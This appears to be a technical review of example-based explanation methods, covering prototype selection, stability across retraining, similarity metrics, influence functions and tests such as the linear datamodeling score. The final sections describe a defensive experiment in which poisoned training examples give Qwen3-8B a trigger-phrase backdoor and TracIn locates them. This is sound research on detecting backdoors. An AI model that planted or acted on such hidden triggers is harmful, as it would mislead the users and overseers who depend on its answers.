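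SPOTgreedy, the main search method for SPOT, adds one prototype at a time by default. *ProtoBandit* (Roy Chaudhuri, Jawanpuria and Mishra, 2022) extends PAM, the classic k-medoids algorithm, to prototypes from a separate dataset, and proves that PAM's first stage then selects the same points as SPOTgreedy. PAM's second stage tries replacing each chosen point with another. In the example, it would replace 4 with 2 and reach the best pair. SPOTgreedy and PAM can therefore give different prototypes for the same data, distance and objective.

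Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra prove that SPOTgreedy's score is at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible. But this doesn't limit how much the selected examples can differ from the best set. The bound is also loose, because each similarity is a large constant minus a distance. For the five numbers under squared distance, the constant must exceed 169. The bound then guarantees only that the average squared distance is below about 63, while a single prototype is enough to bring it down to 22.

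Some searches also add randomness. ProtoBandit samples candidates and data points instead of comparing them all, and needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer similarity calculations. Roy Chaudhuri and colleagues report that its solutions are similar in quality to those of existing methods. Different sets of examples can be similarly good, however, so two runs on the same data may select different ones.

The SPOT paper compared two searches for the same objective on real images, changing only the search. Each search chose prototypes from one collection of photographs to represent another, such as webcam pictures to represent an online shop's product photos. The experiment then used the prototypes' labels to classify the second collection. Over 12 such tasks, SPOTgreedy averaged 86.3% accuracy, while the faster SPOTsimple averaged 78.4%. SPOTsimple counts how many images in the second collection are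 nearest to each candidate and keeps the candidates with the highest counts, without checking whether they cover the same images.

The largest gap was 18 percentage points, although SPOTsimple was slightly ahead on two tasks. Both searches used the same features and the same transport objective, so they must have selected different prototypes wherever their accuracy differed. The experiment doesn't show how many prototypes the two searches had in common.

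MMD-critic averaged 73.0% on the same tasks and ProtoDash 72.1%. Part of SPOT's advantage comes from its transport plan, which also adapts the prototypes to the new collection. When Gurumoorthy and colleagues added a transport plan to the other two methods, MMD-critic's average rose to 77.4% and ProtoDash's to 75.2%. The remaining gap of about nine points between SPOTgreedy and MMD-critic reflects differences in the prototypes and their weights, but we can't tell from it how much is due to the distance and how much to the objective.

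### Distances in the data and in the model

All of these methods need a measure of distance or similarity between examples. A measure based on raw features describes only the data, while one taken from a model depends on what that model learned.

Suppose a network's hidden unit outputs zero for any number up to 3 and the excess over 3 for anything larger. It turns 0, 1, 2, 4 and 13 into 0, 0, 0, 1 and 10. The first three numbers are identical in this layer, so they tie as the best prototype under absolute distance, whereas 2 was the single best prototype for the raw numbers. Another layer or training run could give a different result again.

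A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, gives another measure of similarity. The proximity of two examples is the share of trees that put them in the same leaf. If every tree splits the five numbers at 3, then 4 and 13 have a proximity of 1, although they are 9 apart, while 2 and 4 have a proximity of 0. Rescaling a feature doesn't affect the proximities if the trees still split the examples the same way, but growing a new forest can change them.

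*RFX-Fuse* (Kuchar, 2026) reproduces the prototype rule of Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler, who developed random forests. For each class, the rule finds the example with the most members of that class among its $k$ nearest neighbours by proximity. The prototype is the median of each feature over those neighbours.

A prototype made from the median of each feature may not be a real example. If three neighbours have features (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), their medians are (2, 2), which matches none of them. Kuchar's formula instead returns the example at the centre of the neighbourhood, so the two versions could describe a class differently even with the same forest and $k$. In an analysis of patients, Kuchar's formula would describe a real person, while the medians would give a combination of typical values that may not match any patient.

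Forests can also produce proximities without labels. The trees learn to tell real examples from artificial ones made by shuffling each feature separately. Two examples are then similar because they share combinations of feature values that shuffling destroys, rather than because the trees treat them alike when predicting an outcome. An explanation based on proximities should therefore state what the forest was trained to predict.

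### Scores for different kernels and algorithms

*Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) presents AutoXAI, a tool that searches for the explanation method and settings that best meet a user's stated priorities. In one test, an imaginary security manager wants typical examples of text messages that a spam filter misclassifies. AutoXAI tried k-medoids, MMD-critic and ProtoDash with various settings and scored the results. The table gives each method's best result overall and its best with at most five prototypes. Scores are relative to earlier results, so they can be negative.

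| Method | Prototypes | Representativeness | Diversity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-medoids | 16 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| MMD-critic | 13 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| ProtoDash | 11 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| MMD-critic | 5 | −0.66 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| k-medoids | 5 | −0.44 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| ProtoDash | 5 | −0.58 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

The overall score weights representativeness and having few prototypes at 2 each, and diversity at 1. K-medoids scores highest when the number of prototypes isn't fixed, and MMD-critic scores highest with five prototypes. The second result depends on the weights, because k-medoids would also score highest with five prototypes if diversity had a weight below about 0.8.

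The measure of representativeness may also favour k-medoids. It is the average distance from each message to its nearest prototype, which k-medoids minimises if both use the same distance. MMD-critic is designed to match the overall distribution, so its lower score partly reflects a different aim.

ProtoDash's prototypes were more diverse with a Gaussian kernel than with the alternative, while two search algorithms for k-medoids gave equivalent scores. In this test, the kernel seems to have mattered more than the search algorithm. But Cugny and colleagues compared scores and did not count how many messages two selections shared, so two sets with equal scores could contain entirely different messages.

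### Stability when the data change

Eckert, Ceyhan and Schenck (2026), in *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis*, measured how much different prototype selections overlapped. They divided each of 15 datasets into ten parts and selected prototypes ten times, leaving out a different part each time. They then averaged the Jaccard similarity across all pairs of selections.

The study introduced two methods, TPS and BoundaryTPS, which are based on how groups of points merge as the linking distance grows. It compared them with older methods of shrinking a training set, including condensed nearest neighbour, DROP3 and ICF. Condensed nearest neighbour goes through the data and keeps each example that the examples already kept would misclassify. DROP3 and ICF first remove likely errors, then examples that appear unnecessary.

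The average Jaccard similarities need a correction for chance, because the methods kept different shares of the data. Any two of the ten training sets have 80% of the whole dataset in common. If a method kept a random fraction $r$ of each training set, the expected Jaccard similarity would be about

$$\frac{0.8\,r}{1.8-0.8\,r}.$$

The table applies this formula to the average share of examples each method kept. Its last column gives the score of a classifier that labels each case with the label of the nearest kept example. The score is the geometric mean of the classifier's accuracy in each class.

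| Method | Share kept | Jaccard similarity | Expected by chance | Classification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPS | 22.6% | 0.225 | 0.11 | 0.789 |
| BoundaryTPS | 18.3% | 0.202 | 0.09 | 0.757 |
| Condensed nearest neighbour | 22.6% | 0.170 | 0.11 | 0.836 |
| ICF | 13.1% | 0.157 | 0.06 | 0.639 |
| DROP3 | 10.5% | 0.080 | 0.05 | 0.820 |
| SPOTGreedy | 8.2% | 0.076 | 0.04 | 0.844 |

TPS had the highest Jaccard similarity, but TPS and SPOTGreedy both scored about twice as high as chance, and ICF had a higher ratio to chance than either. Because ratios alone can mislead, the scores can also be compared with 0.8, the Jaccard similarity of a method that always selected the same prototypes except for those in the missing part of the data. TPS was about 16% of the way from chance to 0.8, and SPOTGreedy about 5%. By either calculation, even the most stable selections changed a great deal when a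 ninth of their training data changed.

Some of the instability may come from the settings, which Eckert and colleagues retuned for each training set. SPOTGreedy could keep 10, 20 or 50 examples per class. If tuning chose 10 for one training set and 50 for another, the Jaccard similarity could not exceed 0.2, even if the larger selection contained every example in the smaller one. The study therefore measures the stability of the whole procedure, including tuning, and may understate the stability of SPOTGreedy with fixed settings.

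Condensed nearest neighbour can also return different sets for the same data, depending on the order in which it processes the examples. Suppose 0, 1 and 2 belong to one class and 4 and 13 to another. If the method processes the numbers in the order 1, 0, 2, 4, 13, it keeps 1 and 4. If it goes from largest to smallest, it keeps 13 and 2 on the first pass, then adds 4 on the second because 4 is closer to 2 than to 13.

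Changing the selection algorithm can greatly change the prototypes, even with the same data and distance. On an artificial dataset with three classes, TPS kept 72 examples and BoundaryTPS kept 164. Even if all 72 were among the 164, the Jaccard similarity between the two sets would be only 0.44.

The methods also treat rare classes differently. SPOTGreedy kept equal numbers from every class, while TPS and BoundaryTPS roughly preserved the original proportions. One dataset has about 17.5 examples of the common class for each rare one. With 20 prototypes, equal numbers would mean ten from each class, while the original proportions would mean about 19 common examples and one rare one. A user could form quite different impressions of how common the rare class is.

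It is uncertain how far these results apply to explanations, because many of the methods are meant to train a smaller classifier and so favour examples near the boundary between classes. Such examples can be useful to a classifier without being typical of their class. They are more like the "criticisms" that Kim and colleagues show alongside prototypes than like the prototypes themselves.

The results also don't show how much a selection depends on the distance, because all the stability figures use Euclidean distance and only the data and settings vary. Eckert and colleagues ran one test with Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences in each feature. On a genetic dataset with 97 samples and 24,481 features, TPS lowered the average classification score by 14.75 percentage points compared with using all the data, while BoundaryTPS raised it by 1.72. But they didn't report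 Euclidean results for the same dataset, so the test can't isolate the effect of the distance.

Eckert and colleagues call it an open question how these methods behave under other distances. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi point out that Kim and colleagues also left the effect of the kernel to future work. A direct test would change the distance while keeping the data, the search, the number of prototypes and the random choices fixed, then count how many examples stayed the same.

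### Prototypes inside retrained networks

Some networks learn their prototypes during training, usually as vectors in a hidden layer. These vectors need not match any real example. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) proposes ProtoScore, a set of measures for such networks. Its consistency measure compares one network's prototypes with those of others trained in the same way. It turns the other networks' prototypes back into ordinary inputs, passes these through the first network, and calculates the average distance $\bar d$ between matching prototypes. The score is $\exp(-\bar d)$, so identical prototypes would score 1.

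On ECG200, a dataset of normal and abnormal heartbeats, ten models built with two prototype methods scored from 0.28 to 0.60, which correspond to average distances of 1.27 and 0.51. For comparison, ProtoScore reports an average distance of 0.30 to 0.49 between different prototypes of the same model. If both figures follow the published formulas, prototypes moved further between training runs than the typical distance between two prototypes in one model. Some of that movement may come from errors in converting the prototypes back and forth.

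The score also depends on the scale of the hidden layer, which can change without affecting the predictions. Doubling every coordinate would lower a score from 0.60 to 0.36. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that one model's prototypes are more stable than another's, unless the two hidden layers have comparable scales.

Consistent prototypes can also be poor representatives. The method with the most consistent prototypes reached a consistency of 0.60, but in four of its five models no prototype was close enough to the centre of a cluster to count as representing it. In the other method's models, 57% to 80% of clusters had a representative prototype, although consistency never exceeded 0.46.

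Turning learned vectors into examples that people can inspect requires further choices. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-based Self-Supervised Multimodal Learning for PPG and Accelerometry Signals*, trained a network on pulse and movement recordings from smartwatches, using 10,000 learned prototypes. To illustrate them, they grouped the prototypes into 15 clusters and showed the three recordings with the highest cosine similarity to a cluster's centre. Which recordings appear therefore depends on the clustering and the similarity measure as well as on the training.

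Someone who wants to inspect the prototypes can't rely much on the model's performance to choose how many to use. In a test of detecting whether the wearer was moving, Mao and colleagues got F1 scores of 0.871 with 1,000 prototypes, 0.872 with 10,000 and 0.869 with 100,000. The score was much lower only with 300 prototypes, the smallest number they tried, at 0.619.

Other networks compare parts of an image, such as a bird's beak, with learned prototypes and use the matches to make the prediction. One difficulty in training them, described in *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), is that the prototypes have to fit features that are still changing. Many of these networks also need extra penalties to stop prototypes from becoming the same.

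OPAL fixes the prototypes in advance, at right angles to one another, and trains only the features. What each prototype represents can still differ between runs, because swapping two prototypes of the same class wouldn't change the training loss. One run could use a class's first prototype for the beak and another could use it for the wing. Comparing two runs therefore means matching prototypes by the image parts they respond to, which again requires a measure of similarity.

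### Whether interchangeable prototypes do any harm

Someone could object that this instability doesn't matter. If a dataset contains ten nearly identical photographs of a cat, any of them can represent the group, so a method that shows a different one each time still gives the same explanation. Jaccard similarity would count each substitution as a complete change.

SPOTGreedy's results give this reply some support. For two lists of equal length, a Jaccard similarity of 0.076 means they share about 14% of their examples. Yet SPOTGreedy's selections had the highest classification score in the table, 0.3 percentage points below that of the full training data, so many different selections evidently worked almost equally well.

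A classifier only needs the nearest prototype to have the right label, but people can draw much more from an example. Suppose two loan applicants are close together on 30 financial features, but one is 24 and the other is 61. Either could represent the same group of approved applicants, but a reader who saw only one might form a different idea of whom the bank lends to, depending on which one it was.

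Some substitutions also replace a prototype with a distant point. Among the five numbers, replacing 2 and 13 with 2 and 4 leaves out the extreme value. Missing a small, unusual group could be a serious problem for a hospital that uses prototypes to check which kinds of patient its data include.

A fairer test than Jaccard similarity would measure the distance from each prototype to its closest counterpart in the other selection, and compare this with the usual distance between neighbouring examples. This would allow for near-duplicates, but it also requires choosing a distance. For example, 2 and 4 are close enough in raw value to replace each other, but they never share a leaf in the forest that splits at 3, so they can't replace each other in an explanation of that model.

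## Whether tests can show that one metric is better

Disagreement between metrics would matter less if a test could show which one is best. Some researchers check whether the chosen examples look sensible, and others check whether the scores predict the results of retraining or expose errors planted in the data. *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?*, part of the documentation for the quanda software toolkit, describes how to evaluate these methods as a question that is still open.

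### Three minimal requirements

Hanawa and colleagues tested their 14 metrics on image, text and tabular data, using logistic regressions and neural networks. They studied explanations that give a similar training example as the reason for a prediction. No standard test exists for whether such an explanation reflects the model's reasoning or convinces a user, so they designed tests of minimal requirements. A metric that fails any of these tests is unsuitable, but it may still be poor even if it passes them all.

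In the model-randomisation test, a metric ranks the training examples twice for the same test case, once using the trained model and once using an untrained copy with random weights. If the two rankings correlate highly, the metric depends little on what the model learned. A low correlation shows that the ranking depends on the model, but not that the ranking is correct.

The same-class test requires the top-ranked example to belong to the class the model predicted. An explanation that fails the test might, for example, justify the label "cat" with a similar image of a dog. Hanawa and colleagues argue that people who see such explanations will start to ignore the model, even when its predictions are right.

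The same-subclass test randomly merges a dataset's classes into two new ones and trains a model on the merged labels. The top-ranked example must then come from the same original class as the test case. The test requires this because an explanation should be plausible to all users, and some wouldn't accept a frog as the reason why a cat counts as an animal. Merging at random keeps any particular grouping of the classes from favouring a metric.

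All five gradient metrics passed the randomisation test, as did Euclidean distance and cosine in the last hidden layer. The other similarity metrics failed. The table gives the average share of test cases that passed the other two tests, for five kinds of vector compared by dot product and by cosine.

| Vectors compared | Same class, dot product | Same class, cosine | Same subclass, dot product | Same subclass, cosine |
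|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.336 | 0.669 | 0.346 | 0.621 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.579 | 0.888 | 0.284 | 0.636 |
| All hidden layers | 0.630 | 0.871 | 0.488 | 0.738 |
| Gradients | 0.701 | 0.996 | 0.403 | 0.753 |
| Gradients adjusted by the inverse Hessian | 0.372 | 0.779 | 0.309 | 0.659 |

The last row contains the influence function (dot product) and relative influence (cosine). *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) gives the score for random choice as one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for ten equal-sized classes and 0.25 for four. Influence functions therefore score only slightly above chance.

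Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine, which had the highest average on both tests. But its lead on the subclass test is small, and the cosine between raw inputs scored almost as well on that test as the cosine in the last layer. A metric that ignores the model can therefore produce explanations that look about as plausible as those from a metric that uses it.

### Why long vectors win

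In every row of the table, the cosine did better than the dot product of the same vectors. A dot product also increases with the vector's length, so an example with a cosine of 0.1 outranks one with a cosine of 0.9 if its vector is more than nine times as long.

The influence function has the same weakness, because it is also a dot product:

$$g(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}g(z)=\left(H^{-1/2}g(z_{\text{test}})\right)^\top\left(H^{-1/2}g(z)\right).$$

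In the CIFAR-10 network, influence functions and gradient dot products selected only the few training images with very long gradients, whatever their class.

Gradient cosine has a further advantage on the same-class test. Hanawa and colleagues show that, in logistic regression, it equals the cosine between the two inputs multiplied by the cosine between the two prediction errors. Each error is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct label. With two classes, the second cosine is always 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't. If the inputs contain no negative numbers, as with pixel values, an example from the other class can never outrank one from the same class, so the formula guarantees that gradient cosine passes the test.

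Gradient cosine's score of 0.996 on the same-class test is weaker evidence that it is the better metric, because it uses the training label and the predicted class, while last-layer cosine uses neither. Any metric could score 1 on this test if its designer removed examples of other classes from the list.

### Plausible examples that changed nothing

An example from the right class may have had no effect on the prediction. A method that listed the training images of the predicted class first, in random order, would score 1 on the same-class test, yet most of those images could be removed from the training set without changing the prediction. This method would fail the subclass test, but that test also checks only whether the chosen example resembles the test case.

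The same-class test can also fail a method for a correct answer. For example, suppose a model tells cats from dogs by multiplying a single number, positive for cats and negative for dogs, by a weight of 0.5. The gradient has size 0.38 for a cat at 1 and 0.55 for a dog at −3. Both examples push the weight up, which makes the model more confident about every cat. The influence function therefore ranks the dog as the more helpful example for a new cat, but the test would count choosing the dog as a failure.

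Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine only for explanations by similar examples, and they accept that other kinds of explanation need other metrics. Their result is not evidence that gradient cosine finds the training examples that caused a prediction. In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' tests on MNLI, removing the 50 training examples that gradient cosine ranked highest had no more effect than removing 50 at random.

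### Predicting the results of retraining

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests effects directly by retraining models on random subsets of the training data. It is the Spearman correlation, across subsets, between the sum of a method's scores for the examples in each subset and the output of the model retrained on that subset. The LDS is usually averaged over many test cases. In an invented example, a method gives four training examples scores of 7 (A), 4 (B), 2 (C) and 1 (D).

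| Subset | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 11 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Output after retraining | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The correlation is 0.37. Most of the error comes from the subset of A and B, which has the highest sum but nearly the lowest output, as could happen if A and B were near-duplicates. No other scores would put all six subsets in the right order. Replacing either A or B in that subset with C or D raises the output, so C and D would both need higher scores than A and B. But then C and D together would have the highest sum, even though their output is the lowest.

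*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) lists this assumption, that the effects of individual examples add up, as part of the LDS. The assumption also limits what the LDS can detect. As *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, a test that uses only individual scores can't distinguish different ways examples combine. For instance, the two interchangeable examples described earlier, which scored 0.45 each, would get the same scores if each independently contributed half of the effect.

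The LDS also tests specifically how well a method predicts the change in output, on average over training runs, when a random half of the data is missing. A method that computed leave-one-out effects perfectly would give both of those interchangeable examples a score of zero and would do worse on the LDS than a method that gave each some credit.

Models trained on subsets of the training data may also behave differently from the model that a user wants explained. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) examined datamodels, an attribution method that learns its scores from many such models. For ambiguous cases, about 20% of those models predicted a different class from the model they were meant to explain.

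### Errors in the score itself

The LDS is only an estimate, even of what it is designed to measure. Vary and colleagues identified three sources of error. To measure them, they trained models on hundreds of subsets with many seeds each, including 12,000 models for CIFAR-10.

The first source is the retraining noise described earlier, which pulls every score towards zero. With 20 seeds per subset and the median noise level for CIFAR-10, a perfect prediction of the average outputs would score only about 0.92. For a single test case, this noise shrinks all methods' expected scores by about the same factor, so it shouldn't favour one method over another. But it makes scores hard to compare between studies that use different numbers of seeds.

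The attribution method can be noisy too, because its attributions may depend on which trained model it uses or on random steps in its calculation. This noise can change which method scores higher in a test. Suppose method X would score 0.5 without noise and method Y 0.4, but the variance of the noise is 3 times that of the signal for X and 0.2 times for Y. Using one model each, X scores 0.25 and Y 0.37. With attributions averaged over ten models, X scores 0.44 and Y 0.40. A comparison should therefore use the same number of models for both methods, and its result may hold only for that number.

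The third source is a bias from using few subsets. With $M$ subsets, the expected Spearman correlation differs from its true value $\rho$ by

$$\frac{3(\tau-\rho)}{M+1},$$

where $\tau$ is the true Kendall correlation. If $\rho$ is 0.48 and $\tau$ is 0.33, the average estimate is about 0.44 with ten subsets and 0.48 with 100. Averaging over test cases doesn't remove this bias, and in Vary and colleagues' experiments it was the main part of the error from using few subsets.

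Each source of bias has a proposed correction. On CIFAR-10, the two-seed correction for retraining noise left much less bias than plain averaging over 20 seeds. Two versions of an attribution method's scores were usually enough to predict the LDS it would reach if its scores were averaged over many more versions. With the third bias corrected, 32 subsets gave results as accurate as 96 did without the correction.

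These corrections make it easier to tell whether one method really beats another on the LDS. They don't change what the LDS measures, and neither does tuning a method to raise its score.

### Finding mislabelled images and corrupted answers

Wang, Deng and colleagues note that tests based on practical tasks usually take less computation than the LDS but measure only part of a method's quality.

Li and colleagues trained a network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of which had wrong labels, and set aside 5,000 correctly labelled images. Each method ranked the training images by how much they harmed predictions on the 5,000. A good ranking puts the mislabelled images first. The table gives the share of mislabelled images in the top 1% of each ranking, and average precision, which summarises that share over all possible cut-offs. A random ranking would score about 0.2 on both.

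| Method | Average precision: loss | Logit | Hard margin | Top 1%: loss | Logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 | 0.843 | 0.995 | 0.899 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 | 0.810 | 0.970 | 0.902 |
| Inverse Hessian | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 | 0.964 | 0.995 | 0.992 |

The best method depends on the behaviour measured. Replacing the loss with the logit of the correct class raised TracIn's average precision from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered that of the inverse-Hessian method from 0.535 to 0.421, which reversed their ranking. A study that used only one of these measures would not have shown the reversal.

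The choice also affected the retrained model's accuracy. Removing the 10% of images that TracIn ranked as most harmful raised test accuracy by 3.20 percentage points when TracIn used the logit and by 1.06 when it used the loss. The gain was 2.21 points for the inverse-Hessian method with the hard margin.

Li and colleagues conclude that no behaviour measure is best for every method. Within the top 1%, however, the logit had the highest precision for all three methods, with a negligible lead over the hard margin for the inverse-Hessian method. Someone who plans to check 450 images by hand would choose the logit with any of them. The reversal appears only further down the ranking, so it matters more to someone who wants to clean the whole dataset.

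These figures are averages over three training runs, and such results can be noisy. In a 2023 study, Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks 50 times on data with 10% wrong labels, and the share of these errors that a method caught varied widely from run to run.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with answers and written rationales. Some training examples had a wrong answer, and others had a rationale that didn't match the question. Average precision for finding the wrong answers was between 0.64 and 0.94 when the behaviour was the logit or margin of the answer, but between 0.11 and 0.13 when it was the loss on the rationale. The loss on the rationale worked better for finding mismatched rationales, where gradient similarity reached 0.596, compared with 0.242 for the answer margin.

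Both tests used the same model and training data, so the reversal comes from what the researchers were looking for. Using the loss on the whole response doesn't avoid the choice of what to look for. Because the answer is a small part of the response, it has little effect on the average, and this measure found mismatched rationales more easily than wrong answers.

### Examples that recur in many explanations

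Mislabelled and ambiguous examples are useful to someone cleaning data, but they can spoil explanations by appearing in many of them. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, using a classifier of dog and fish photographs. They call training examples with high loss "class outliers". Influence functions often selected the same ambiguous images for unrelated test images. With five images per explanation, two randomly chosen explanations shared about one image on average (a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.14).

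Relative influence, which corrects for how much an example affects the model as a whole, lowered the overlap to 0.03 and raised the average similarity between the test image and the chosen examples from 0.52 to 0.76. It gives better explanations by these two measures.

They then tested whether explanations reveal a rule the model has learned. They changed the labels in a set of text messages to follow simple rules, with some exceptions. For example, they added 110 French messages and labelled 88 as spam and 22 as normal. After checking that the model had learned the rule, they measured what share of the examples given to explain a French test message were also French. Across three such rules, the average share was between 0.76 and 0.82 for influence functions and between 0.2 and 0.3 for relative influence.

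The exceptions explain much of relative influence's lower score. A French message labelled as normal contradicts the rule, so the model fits it badly and it has a high loss. Users need to see such messages to understand how the model treats French ones, but relative influence ranks them lower because they have large effects everywhere. *AIDE* reports that relative influence scored 0.25 on the exceptions to the French rule and 0.59 on the messages that followed it, while influence functions scored above 0.9 on both.

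Nematov and colleagues call the share "correctness", but this test also has a weakness, because French messages resemble one another and a search for similar text could find them without using the model. The method in *AIDE* considers similarity to the test case as well as influence, and gives similarity four times the weight. It had the highest share for nearly every rule and kind of message. That may show that similarity helps to find relevant influences, or only that the test favours similarity.

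### How people read the examples

If an example is meant to help someone understand a prediction, the obvious test is to ask users, but there is little evidence of this kind.

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that people can read the same influential example in two ways. Suppose a classifier labels a cat as a carnivore, and the explanation is a training image of a tiger. A user may take the tiger as a similar case that the model treated the same way, or as a cause of the prediction, which would have been different without it. Either way, the image doesn't show which features of the tiger the model used, so one user may think of its stripes and another of the cat family. The argument draws on psychology, and they did not test it on users.

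In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues interviewed ten people who use or develop machine learning at work. None had heard of explaining predictions with training examples, and some users of finished systems had no interest in the training data. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) also found that end users and developers have different priorities.

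They then asked 31 developers to investigate two errors, one by a bird classifier and one by a credit-scoring model. The developers could define an example's relevance as the effect of removing it, changing its label or giving it more weight. They could also choose the behaviour measure and how many examples to see. They chose removal in 38% of cases, extra weight in 39% and a changed label in 23%. Nobody asked for just one example, and 64% of the choices were for ten, the maximum.

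The developers' choices depended on what they thought had gone wrong. For example, a developer who suspected that the training data lacked variety wanted to know the effect of adding data. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues conclude that no definition of influence was dominant, but the sample is small, and developers may have preferred the loss for the bird classifier. Of the 30 choices for that task, 18 were for the loss, nine for the probability of the true class and three for the probability of the predicted class. A standard test gives this split a p-value of about 0.003 before correction for multiple tests. Some participants tried every setting and submitted the one that improved performance most, which suggests that they would treat conflicting explanations as options to choose from.

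The evaluation of *AIDE* included 33 volunteers, from master's students to professors. Depending on their experience and the kind of prediction, between 67% and 88% agreed that the explanation helped them understand the prediction. Nematov and colleagues left out other methods because participants might have guessed which one the researchers preferred. The ratings therefore can't show that AIDE is better than another method. People can also feel that they understand a model when they don't.

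None of these studies gave people two conflicting sets of influential examples for the same prediction, so it is unknown whether users would notice the conflict, trust the model less or believe whichever set they saw first. The studies also did not test whether the examples helped people predict what the model would do next, which would be a better measure of understanding than people's own ratings.

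### Whether choosing a test also chooses a question

The results so far suggest that a test can't show which metric is better in general, because each test favours metrics that address the same question as the test. If so, the methods' ranking should change from test to test. The table compares results for influence functions and two alternatives. The last row uses five examples per explanation.

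| Test | Influence function | Similarity of representations | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | 0.372 | 0.888 | 0.779 |
| Mislabelled images (average precision) | 0.535 | 0.216 | – |
| Labelling rules | 0.80 | – | 0.30 |

Influence functions come last on the first test and first on the other two. The rows come from different studies with different models and data, so the sizes of the gaps aren't comparable, but the reversals follow from how the methods work. Mislabelled or exceptional examples have large gradients, so they rank near the top by influence. This lowers the method's score when the test is to find a typical example of the same class, and raises it when the test is to find errors or exceptions.

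This conclusion has limits. A metric that uses only raw inputs can't explain what a model learned, whichever test one prefers. Once the question is fixed, a test can also show large differences between methods. For example, Li and colleagues added poisoned examples to Qwen3-8B's training data. These taught the model to give a certain wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context. Other training examples paired the same trigger in a harmless context with correct answers.

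When the behaviour to be explained was the answer logit, TracIn found the poisoned examples with an average precision of 0.872, while the three other gradient methods reached at most 0.221. Representation similarity reached 0.492, but it picked out harmless examples containing the trigger about twice as often as random selection. Removing the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest and retraining the model reduced the attack's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on ordinary questions.

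This is good evidence that, of the methods tested, TracIn was the best at finding the source of such an attack. The researchers could measure its precision only because they had planted the poisoned examples themselves. For an ordinary prediction, nobody has a list of the responsible examples to compare with, so the closest available test is to remove the examples a method selects, retrain the model and see whether the prediction changes.
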